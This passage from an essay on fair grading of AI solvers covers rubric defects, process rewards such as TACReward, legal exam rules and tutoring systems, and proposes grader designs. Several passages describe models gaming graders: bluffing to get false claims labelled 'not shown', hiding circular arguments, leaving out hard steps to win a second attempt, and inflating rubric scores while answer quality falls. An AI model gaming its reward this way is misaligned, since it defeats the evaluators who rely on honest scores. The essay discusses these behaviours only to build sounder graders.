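Reducing the weight of the pairing criteria doesn't solve this. If they made up only a tenth of the grade, the theorem-first solutions would get 0.9 instead of 0.5, but their adjusted score would still be −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. In a real rubric, scores on other criteria would usually vary too, which would weaken the effect. A better remedy is to replace the two pairing criteria with one that requires a valid reason for the total.

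*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls criteria like the pairing ones "rigid". This is one of nine rubric defects the paper lists, based on experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. A rigid criterion is stricter or narrower than the task, for example because it requires one method when several would do. If the task is to write Python code that reads a data file, the rubric should test whether the code reads the file correctly, not whether it uses a particular library.

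To test whether such defects can be detected, the researchers had a language model damage 60 expert-written rubrics. In one version, it rewrote half of the criteria to require a specific wording, order or method. GPT-5.5 then simulated five experts, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. On a scale from −1 (none think so) to 1 (all do), the average fell by 0.87 for office tasks and 0.42 for command-line tasks. Asking whether a criterion is essential therefore catches much of the rigidity, though a requirement copied unthinkingly from a reference solution may be harder to spot than one added on purpose.

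The researchers also compared the same simulated panel's votes with the weights in the undamaged rubrics. Of the 48 rubrics where they could make this comparison, ten tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. An expert who met the essential criteria and skipped the rest would score especially low on those ten.

### Points for including things

A rubric can put a concise expert at a disadvantage even if none of its criteria are rigid. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require something to be absent or check whether claims are true had 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

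Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because it is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer can be bloated or misleading. Medical checklists that gave students a mark for every question they asked had the same consequence.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a strong judge. Three other models compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The model changed in the direction that the weights favored, though this doesn't prove that the weighting caused the decline.

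*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the scoring arithmetic more directly. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the reward is a sum of points, a response can make up for a missed decision with advice that nobody asked for.

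After training, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria ask, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the score on the physicians' criteria, so length alone does not explain the drop.

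The proposed remedy groups related criteria and awards a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. With this change, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's, and the score on the detailed rubrics reached 35.0.

Grouping criteria makes sense for an emergency, where good general advice can't replace the instruction to call an ambulance. It is risky when a criterion describes only one of several methods. If the three criteria for the odd-number sum formed a single group, the theorem-first solution would get 0 instead of 0.5. A developer needs to know that each criterion is necessary before grouping them.

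### Trying a rubric on several solvers

One way to check whether a rubric penalizes acceptable work is to see what competent solvers do. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call a criterion unfair if attempts that fulfill the task's stated intent still fail it. Their system has AI agents attempt a task, then grades every attempt against every criterion, citing evidence. Another agent looks for unfair criteria and for important differences between attempts that no criterion covers. A separate agent then repairs the rubric, and the system tests it again.

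RubricCraft was tested on spreadsheet tasks that come with a reference workbook. One task was to audit a financial model and, among other things, replace typed-in numbers with formulas where appropriate. The reference had the number 0.053 typed into a cell. A solver replaced it with a link to another cell, which calculated the same 0.053 from its two components. The benchmark's automatic checker counted this as one of 46 unwanted changes and failed the workbook. Under the RubricCraft rubric, which accepted equivalent links, the workbook got full marks.

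Attempts by three different models led to rubric repairs for 20 tasks in which an earlier test with a single attempt had found nothing wrong. AI reviewers audited 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four were neutral and four made it worse. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. When most solvers disagree with a reference, graders therefore have good reason to check it before marking the solvers down.

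Solvers can agree and still be wrong, and some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three solvers shared. On the repaired tasks, the rubrics also passed 61% of one model's 19 outputs that differed substantially from the reference, up from 11%. Some of those outputs were right where the reference was wrong, but others were wrong. Comparing solvers also reveals an unfair criterion only if at least one of them takes the path that the criterion penalizes, so it may miss criteria that penalize an expert's rare method.

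Rubric repairs based on a single attempt didn't measurably improve grading. Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute those rubrics' advantage over simpler ones to how the system originally wrote them, including its access to the reference workbook. The evidence for testing with several solvers comes mainly from the small audit and AI reviewers' judgment.

### How law examiners handle another path

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, covers two rules in German examination law that address this situation. An examiner must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. The examiner also must not count the same error twice. The first rule only stops the examiner from marking the solution wrong, so a weakly argued alternative can still earn fewer points than a strong one.

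Suppose an exam case asks whether two people made a contract and, if so, whether one of them broke it. A rubric has to distinguish three situations:

- A candidate argues defensibly that there was no contract. The question of a breach doesn't arise, and the candidate neither gains nor loses points for it, unless the exam asks for an answer in the alternative.
- A candidate wrongly concludes that there was no contract. The examiner marks that error, then judges what follows against the candidate's own conclusion. Leaving out the breach is a consequence of the first error, and its weight is up to the examiner.
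- A candidate makes a new mistake while discussing the breach. That mistake counts separately.

LeanPRM uses a harsher rule for mathematical proofs and labels every step after the first error incorrect. The difference is partly justified, because a proof that relies on a false claim doesn't establish its theorem, however good the later steps are, while an examiner wants to know whether the candidate can apply the law. But a tutor or developer who wants to know what a solver can do would learn more from the legal rule.

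An examiner who accepts an alternative path must still decide how to total the points. In Nagl's example, the first question is worth four points and the second is worth six. Suppose a candidate earns three points on the first question and defensibly stops there. Scoring the candidate out of ten gives 30%, which penalizes a legitimate path, while scoring out of four gives 75% for much less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule that gives each path comparable opportunities to score.

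The odd-number rubric has the same problem. If the judge marks the two pairing criteria "not applicable" to the theorem-first solution, that solution gets five points out of five, but so does someone who guessed 2,500. A better rubric would give the theorem its own path, with five points for stating and proving it, so the guesser would stay at five out of ten.

Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on alternative paths or follow-on errors. This is some cause for concern because one language-model judge in an earlier study disagreed with human graders especially often about results that candidates had reached by a different path from the reference. Nagl proposes testing a grader by changing a good answer so that it takes another defensible path, then checking that the answer keeps its credit.

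### Comparing answers without a list

A grader could say which of two answers is better instead of using a list. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers try both approaches on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written answers to each task at three intended levels of quality. Each lawyer scored the answers to some tasks with a rubric written by legal experts and compared the answers to other tasks in pairs.

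| Measure | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, after combining the lawyers' judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual judgments that favored the better answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Guessing would pick the better answer half the time, so individual lawyers were far from perfect with either method. But when comparing answers, they picked the better one often enough that their combined judgments produced a good ranking. Their combined rubric scores did not. About three-quarters of the time, they gave answers of different quality the same number of points on a given criterion.

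A lawyer who compares two answers can credit a good argument that no criterion mentions. This should help solvers who use unlisted methods, but it may not help concise ones. The better answers tended to be longer, and when Yang and colleagues reversed which answer in a pair was longer, they estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the best answers was associated with length. This isn't necessarily a bias, because a thorough legal answer may need more words. But the instructions for the best answers had asked for completeness and explicit reasoning, so we can't tell from the study how the lawyers would have treated an expert's short answer.

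Comparisons also produce a ranking without reasons. Developers can train a model on such a ranking, but it gives a candidate no basis for contesting a grade. Nagl considers it better suited to leaderboards than to exams.

### A reward for following the teacher's steps

*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents TACReward (trace, alignment and check), the most direct case of rewarding the expected path. TACReward is designed for mathematics and scores how closely a student model's reasoning follows the sequence of steps in a teacher model's reasoning.

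First, a language model labels each line of both solutions with one of 20 activities, such as "Formulate Strategy", "Apply Theorem" or "Check Validity". The resulting list is the solution's trace. The method then borrows from process mining, techniques that companies use to check whether recorded work followed the intended procedure. An algorithm turns the student's trace into a diagram of allowed sequences. If no activity repeats, the diagram allows only the student's sequence.

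Next, the program aligns the teacher's trace with the diagram as cheaply as possible. A matching activity costs nothing, and an activity that appears on only one side costs 1. Fitness measures how well the two match:

fitness = 1 − cost / worst possible cost.

The maximum penalty, calculated as if nothing matched, is the number of activities in the teacher's trace plus the number in the shortest sequence the diagram allows.

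Precision measures how little freedom the diagram leaves. At each point in the teacher's trace, the program divides one, the number of next activities in the trace, by the number the diagram allows, and then averages the results. The final reward is the harmonic mean of fitness and precision, 2 × fitness × precision / (fitness + precision).

Suppose the teacher formulates a strategy, applies a known formula, simplifies, checks the result and concludes. An expert formulates a strategy, applies the formula and concludes. Three activities match, and 2 are unmatched: the teacher's simplifying and checking. If nothing matched, there would be 5 + 3 = 8 unmatched activities, so the expert's fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The diagram allows only one activity at each point, so precision is 1 and the reward is 0.86.

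The table applies the same formulas to other invented solutions. The last row assumes that the diagram shows the repeated work as a loop.

| Student's solution | Cost | Fitness | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same five activities as the teacher | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omits simplifying and checking | 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Checks before simplifying | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
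| Formulates a strategy, applies a theorem, concludes | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Applies the formula and simplifies twice, then checks and concludes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

None of these calculations depends on whether the student's steps are valid. The expert loses points for skipping or reordering steps, and most of all for using another method, while a student who does the same work twice loses very little. Lee and colleagues call an activity that only the teacher performs "a missing logical step", but the expert may not have needed it.

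Two features of the method reduce the penalty. The activities are broad, so two solutions that use different formulas can have identical traces. Lee and colleagues also add the alignment score to a reward for the right answer. If a right answer is worth one point, the expert's shortcut gets 1.86, while a wrong answer that follows the teacher perfectly gets 1.00. But when all of a model's attempts are right, only the alignment scores differ, and an algorithm that adjusts rewards within that group of attempts will push the model away from the shortcut, as in the odd-number example.

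### Better accuracy after training

Lee and colleagues added the alignment reward to four reinforcement learning algorithms and trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 240 steps with each. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests. Before training, the model averaged 19.4.

| Algorithm | Without the alignment reward | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 17.2 | 30.7 |
| GRPO | 19.9 | 22.5 |
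| RLOO | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| PPO | 22.3 | 20.8 |

The paper reports averages of 32.5 for GSPO with the alignment reward and 24.3 for the untrained model, but the individual scores it lists average 30.7 and 19.4. GSPO's gain is still large, but more than half of it comes from one Korean university entrance exam, where the score rose from 16.7% to 53.3%. The gains with GRPO and RLOO were modest, and PPO did slightly worse.

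In a longer run of 3,000 steps with GSPO, another 7-billion-parameter model improved on all five tests, for example from 53.8% to 67.7% on olympiad problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on four and got worse on the fifth. The researchers compared these models with other published models but not with models trained for equally long with GSPO and no alignment reward, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from following the teacher.

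Rewarding a student for following the teacher's steps can improve average accuracy and still penalize experts unfairly. Lee and colleagues found that correct solutions followed the teacher's sequence more closely, on average, than incorrect ones. A weak student that departs from the sequence has often become confused or forgotten to check something. A reward that discourages every departure can therefore raise average accuracy by preventing many mistakes, even though it also prevents a few good shortcuts. The strict graders of olympiad proofs made a similar tradeoff.

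The penalty for omissions may not be the most useful part of the reward. With GSPO, rewarding fitness alone gave an average of 24.3 and longer reasoning, while rewarding precision alone gave 26.7 and shorter reasoning. In one detailed example, the model trained with the full reward had lower fitness than the model trained without it (0.54 against 0.78) but much higher precision (0.67 against 0.20). It scored better on that problem because its reasoning wandered less, not because it included more of the teacher's steps.

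As with unexplained steps in proofs, whether the alignment reward helps depends on how many of the student's departures from the teacher's steps are mistakes. That share should fall as the student improves, until the reward mostly discourages valid work. Lee and colleagues assume that the teacher reasons more maturely than the student, and they expect the alignment reward to matter mostly early in training and the reward for right answers to guide the model later. A developer could reduce the alignment reward over time, or stop applying it to solutions that a reliable checker has already accepted.

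The researchers also tried weaker teachers. Reducing the teacher's accuracy from 94% to 68% lowered the student's score on olympiad problems only from 20.6% to 17.3%. They conclude that a teacher's sequence of steps can be useful even when its answer is wrong. But according to the paper's main results, the 1.5-billion-parameter model named in this comparison scored 40.0% on the same test before training, so we can learn little from these students about how the method performs when it works well.

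Researchers could test whether the reward suppresses expert shortcuts by collecting correct solutions that differ from the teacher's and tracking how often the model produces each kind during training. If solutions that start with the theorem disappeared while accuracy rose, average accuracy would not reveal the loss. That loss might not matter on routine problems, where the teacher's method works just as well, but it would on a problem that only the theorem can solve.

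Lee and colleagues suggest extending the method to fields with a prescribed procedure, such as loan assessment, where a credit analyst's standard steps could replace the teacher's trace. The penalty for omissions is easier to defend there, because if an analyst never checks an applicant's income, nobody can deduce it from the rest of the file. The same is true of the answer to a question that a doctor didn't ask.

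## Tutoring systems that accept skipped and reordered steps

Designers of tutoring software had to deal with unexpected steps decades before anyone trained a language model on step scores. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) reviews ten years of tutors for algebra, geometry and the programming language Lisp. These programs comment on students' work as they do it, so the programs often have to respond to steps their designers didn't plan for.

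VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* lists three ways a program can treat a step it doesn't recognize: mark it wrong, mark it right, or tell the student that it doesn't recognize it. The paper also distinguishes the step a student enters from the thinking behind it. Going from 2.3x = 42.45 to x = 18.46 looks like one step, but the student has divided, worked out 18.4565… and rounded. A designer therefore has to decide how much a student may do between one line and the next.

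### One equation, three tutors

The usual school method for solving 3x + 4 = x + 6 is to move the smaller x term first, which gives 2x + 4 = 6, then 2x = 2, then x = 1. A student who writes only 3x = x + 2 and x = 1 has reordered the steps by moving the constant first, and has skipped 2x = 2.

A model-tracing tutor contains if-then rules like the ones in Anderson's theory of skill. After each entry, the program runs its rules from the current state of the problem to generate every correct next entry. If the student's entry is among them, the tutor accepts it and credits the student with the rules that produced it. Aleven (2010), in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, describes a tutor for adding fractions such as 1/6 + 3/8. It accepts 24, 48 or even 624 as the new denominator, because one rule allows any common multiple. If the student enters 14, the tutor can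 explain the error, because that entry matches a rule for the common mistake of adding the denominators. It marks an entry of 9 wrong because no rule produces it.

With suitable rules for equations, such a tutor accepts 3x = x + 2 because a single rule, subtracting 4 from both sides, produces it. Reaching x = 1 from there takes two rules, one to subtract x from both sides and one to divide by 2. The tutor can search chains of several rules, but in Aleven's account it follows each chain only until a rule produces something the student would enter. If the rules treat 2x = 2 as a line to be written, the search stops there and the tutor rejects x = 1. To prevent this, the designer has to write the rules so that the student can do the subtraction mentally.

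Aleven, McLaren and colleagues designed example tracing, which doesn't require general rules, for tutor authors who don't program (*A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, 2009). The author solves the problem on the student's screen, once for each acceptable method, and the software records the solutions as paths in a diagram called a behavior graph. The author can mark a step as optional or allow a group of steps in any order. The tutor accepts an entry if at least one path is consistent with both that entry and all the student's earlier ones.

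The any-order setting works when the steps are the same in any order, as when a student copies the digits of two numbers into a subtraction problem. In an equation, a student who moves the constant first writes 3x = x + 2 as the next line instead of 2x + 4 = 6, so the author has to record a separate path, with 2x = 2 marked as optional.

A constraint-based tutor checks the student's current work against principles of the subject, regardless of the steps that led to it. Ohlsson's *Constraint-Based Modeling* (2015) traces the idea to research on skill learning in the 1980s. Each constraint states when it applies and what must then be true. In an example from Mitrovic, Koedinger and Martin's *A Comparative Analysis of Cognitive Tutoring and Constraint-Based Modeling* (2003), if a student has used two known angles of a triangle to calculate the third, the result must be 180° minus the sum of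 the other two.

For the equation, a designer could write the constraint "if the student has entered an equation, the correct value of x must satisfy it." Since x = 1 satisfies both of the student's lines, the tutor accepts them without checking their order or whether steps are missing between them.

The table shows how the three tutors would treat these lines and some others, assuming that the constraint-based tutor has only this one constraint.

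| Student's line | Model tracing | Example tracing | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = x + 2 | Accepts | Accepts if the author recorded this path | Accepts |
| x = 1 straight after it | Accepts if the rules can do 2x = 2 mentally | Accepts if 2x = 2 is optional | Accepts |
| 3x + 104 = x + 106 | Rejects unless a rule allows adding 100 | Rejects unless recorded | Accepts |
| 3x = x + 10 | Rejects, and can explain the error if it has a rule for it | Rejects, and can explain the error if the author recorded it | Rejects |
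| x = 1 as the only line, found by trying numbers | Accepts if the rules can do the rest mentally | Accepts if every earlier step is optional | Accepts |

### What the flexibility costs

In model tracing, the search grows quickly with the number of steps a student skips. There are four ways to begin 3x + 4 = x + 6 by moving one term. If four moves were available at every point, the program would have to examine four results for one move, 16 more for two, 64 more for three and 256 more for four. Limiting the number of moves in a sequence keeps the search manageable, but the program then can't distinguish a valid leap beyond the limit from a mistake.

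Listing every acceptable line is harder in physics, because students can combine equations in so many ways. VanLehn gives the example of a car that starts from rest and reaches speed v in time t. A student using the physics tutor Andes can enter the distance directly as d = (v/2) × t, which combines three principles. If a problem has N basic equations, students can combine them in roughly 2ᴺ ways, or about a thousand for ten equations. A complete list is impractical for all but the simplest problems, so Andes checks equations by another method.

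An example-tracing tutor can accept only the solution paths its author anticipated. Waalkens, Aleven and Taatgen (2013), in *Does supporting multiple student strategies lead to greater learning and motivation?*, built an equation tutor that accepted every reasonable method. They needed 96 paths for 2(x + 1) + 1 = 5, because they had found seven methods and students could write most operations with or without an intermediate line such as 2x + 1 − 1 = 5 − 1. Two of the methods gave eight paths each and the other five gave 16 each.

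Many school problems have far fewer paths. Aleven, McLaren and colleagues report in *Example-tracing Tutors* that developers converted about 95% of the problem sets in two older rule-based tutors, one for mathematics and one for genetics, to example tracing without simplifying the possible solutions. Equation solving was among the exceptions, and developers later rebuilt the equation tutor with rules so it could recognize more variations. Where example tracing works, an hour of instruction takes roughly 50 to 100 hours to develop, compared with earlier estimates of 200 to 300 hours for tutoring systems in general.

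Constraint-based tutors tolerate the most variation. As Mitrovic and colleagues point out, they accept any solution that violates no constraint, whereas model-tracing tutors treat solutions they can't match as incorrect. The line 7x = 7 would pass the constraint in the example, although no sensible step leads there. Constraint-based tutors usually can't advise a student on strategy, because they check solutions without modeling how to find them. Researchers disagree about how the two approaches compare. After Mitrovic and Ohlsson published a detailed critique of a comparison by Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal, the three replied in *An Assessment of Constraint-Based Tutors*.

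When a student skips steps, any tutoring system has less evidence of what the student knows. In VanLehn's example, a student asked to solve 3(x − 3) = 3 writes only x = 4. The student might have expanded the brackets, divided both sides by 3, or tried 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn. Each method is evidence of a different skill, and the tutor can't determine which one to credit from the answer alone.

Errors are also harder to diagnose when students skip steps. If a student goes straight from 2 − 5x = 12 to x = 2, when the answer is −2, the mistake could be in any of the missing steps. VanLehn suggests that an instructor might want the tutor to hint at the next small step, −5x = 12 − 2, rather than the final answer.

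Tutoring systems partly make up for this by combining evidence from many problems. Some estimate how likely a student is to have mastered each rule and update the estimate as the student works. A student who found x = 4 by trying whole numbers will get stuck on 3(x − 3) = 4, where x is 13/3. An AI grader given only one solution has no evidence from other problems to use.

### When a tutor rejects correct steps

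The experiment by Waalkens and colleagues shows how often a strict tutor rejects correct steps, at least for beginners. They gave each of 57 students entering seventh or eighth grade one of three versions of the equation tutor. The strict version required students to write every intermediate line and follow a fixed order. The flexible version still required the standard method but let students skip intermediate lines and choose which term to move first. The third version accepted any reasonable method.

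The strict version rejected an average of 6.67 mathematically valid steps per student, compared with 0.75 for the flexible version. Most of the rejected steps did not follow the order the tutor required. When students could leave out intermediate lines, they did so 17% of the time. On equations that required moving two terms, they departed from the textbook order 38% of the time.

The rejections had no measurable effect on learning or motivation. Students who used the strict version solved 15% of the unfamiliar equations on the final test, compared with 28% and 30% for the other two groups, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few students. The strict tutor displayed a message explaining that such a step was not mathematically wrong but that students should follow the standard method, whereas a reward of zero gives a language model no explanation.

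The study provides little evidence about unlisted methods. Even with the third version, students used another method on only 4% of the simpler equations with brackets and 9% of the harder ones. Beginners rarely know a second method, so the tutor had few chances to reject one.

There can also be good reasons for a tutor to reject a correct step. The geometry tutor that Aleven describes doesn't let students work out several angles mentally and enter only the last one. Its designers wanted students to record each angle so that they had less to remember. VanLehn defines an "incorrect" step as one that the tutor should comment on to meet its teaching goals, so an "incorrect" step need not be false. A grader that reports whether a solution is valid should not use that definition.

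### Matching designs for AI graders

Developers of AI graders have similar options. The table compares five of them, and several can be combined.

| Design | What it needs | Skipped steps | Reordered steps | Unlisted methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels for "wrong" and "not shown" | A grader that can tell a gap from an error | Yes | No | No |
| Ask the solver to fill the gap before scoring | Another exchange with the solver, and a check of the new lines | Yes | No | If the solver can justify the method |
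| Check the order against logical dependencies | A list of the earlier results each step uses | No | Yes | Only their order |
| Several reference solutions | Someone to anticipate the methods | If a reference skips them too | If a reference uses that order | Only the methods listed |
| Check the result and key claims, whatever the path | Claims that every correct solution must establish, and a reliable way to check them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

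Separate labels are easy to add, and they would have kept the expert's one-line factorization from getting the same −1 as a false one. The instructors behind the Andes tutor considered a similar scheme, with yellow for equations that were true but unnecessary, green for correct ones and red for incorrect ones, but they decided to keep the display simple.

A bluffing model would try to get its false claims labeled "not shown" if that label carried a smaller penalty. ProofGrader mislabeled false claims this way in some olympiad proofs, and Huang and Yang didn't measure how often their checker did. The label is safer if it means that the grader hasn't yet determined whether the step is true. Anything that depends on the step would then stay unscored until somebody determines that.

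When a grader can't tell whether a student understands a skipped step, it can quote the lines on either side of the gap and ask for what comes between them. For the jump from 3x = x + 2 to x = 1, one more line, such as 2x = 2, is enough. Some tutoring systems already ask similar questions. When a student wants help with an equation that Andes can't recognize, Andes asks what the student was trying to enter.

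The solver should supply the missing lines, because a capable grader might prove a claim that the solver had only guessed. The grader should also hold the solver to the original claim, or a model could replace a false statement with a similar true one while appearing to explain it. Even with both rules, a student who guessed x = 1 could easily add 2x = 2 afterwards.

A model could learn during training to leave out every difficult step and wait to be asked about it, which would give it a second attempt. A small penalty for each question would discourage this, but a large one would again penalize skipping steps. The developer could instead penalize only questions that the model fails to answer. This would avoid penalizing an expert's sound shortcut, though the model would also lose nothing by waiting.

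Qu and colleagues tested a broader rewriting procedure, which could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Asking the solver to fill a single gap would avoid that danger because the original answer stays fixed. To test this approach, researchers could give a grader pairs of sound and false shortcuts, then count how many of each it accepted before and after the solver filled the gap.

The geometry tutor accepts angles in any order, provided that the student has already entered the ones each calculation needs. A grader with a finished solution can also let a writer use a theorem before proving it, as in the theorem-first solution to the sum of odd numbers. The grader draws an arrow from each result to the steps that use it, then looks for a loop. That solution has none, because the proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² doesn't use the total of 2,500. If it did, the argument would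 be circular and the grader should reject it.

A model could pass the check with a false conclusion by listing plausible premises for it, since an argument can be free of loops and still be wrong. It could also hide a loop by rewording the conclusion and using it as a premise. The grader therefore has to check that each step follows from its premises, in addition to checking the arrows for loops.

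Working out which steps depend on which others is also difficult. Shihab and colleagues' program produced invalid rearrangements, which suggests that tracking which step defines each variable isn't enough. A step can also depend on an assumption stated in words, such as "suppose x is not 0".

An AI grader can compare ideas instead of exact lines, so it doesn't need 96 reference solutions for a school equation. One for each substantially different method might be enough. Rare methods are hard to find, especially if a language model writes the references and offers only the common ones. Trying a rubric on several solvers, as RubricCraft does, can reveal some of the missing methods.

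With several references, a bluffing model also has more paths to imitate. It might copy the opening of one solution and the ending of another, and get credit for both without connecting them. Example-tracing tutors guard against this: once a student's entries fit only one path, the tutor accepts only steps on that path. A grader could likewise mark each solution against a single reference, unless the solver explains how parts from different references fit together.

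Checking the result and key claims comes closest to constraint-based tutoring, and it handles all three departures. For the factorization of x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4, every correct solution must establish that the factors multiply to the original polynomial, that none can be factored further, and that their values at x = 1 add up to 10. It doesn't have to use any particular identity or substitution.

However, accepting any solution that violates no constraint, as a constraint-based tutor does, is dangerous in training. A constraint takes effect only when a student has written something it applies to, so a solution with few claims can avoid most constraints. "The sum is 10" would pass any test that checked only the claims it contained. The grader therefore has to require a list of key claims. But each required claim makes the list more like a conventional marking scheme, and an expert can lose marks again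 if the list includes a claim that only one method needs.

Researchers have tested a similar approach, flexible marking instructions, which made o3 a more accurate grader but made two weaker graders less accurate. Persuasive wording is less likely to affect mechanical checks such as Lean's, but these checks cover fewer claims, and someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the solver wrote.

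### Combining the checks

A developer could run the easy checks first and ask questions only about what remains. For the expert's factorization, an algebra program multiplies the five factors and confirms that they give the original polynomial, then confirms the sum. The solution has only one line, so there is no order to check. The only claim the grader labels "not shown" is that none of the factors can be factored further, so it prompts the expert to justify it. The expert replies that the three quadratics have no real roots, and gets full marks.

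The false factorization, (x² + 2)(x² − 2)(x² + 1)(x + 1)(x − 1), does not multiply out to the original polynomial, so the grader rejects it without asking for an explanation. If a solver writes only "the sum is 10", which is correct, the grader asks for the factors, and a solver who guessed then has to work out the problem.
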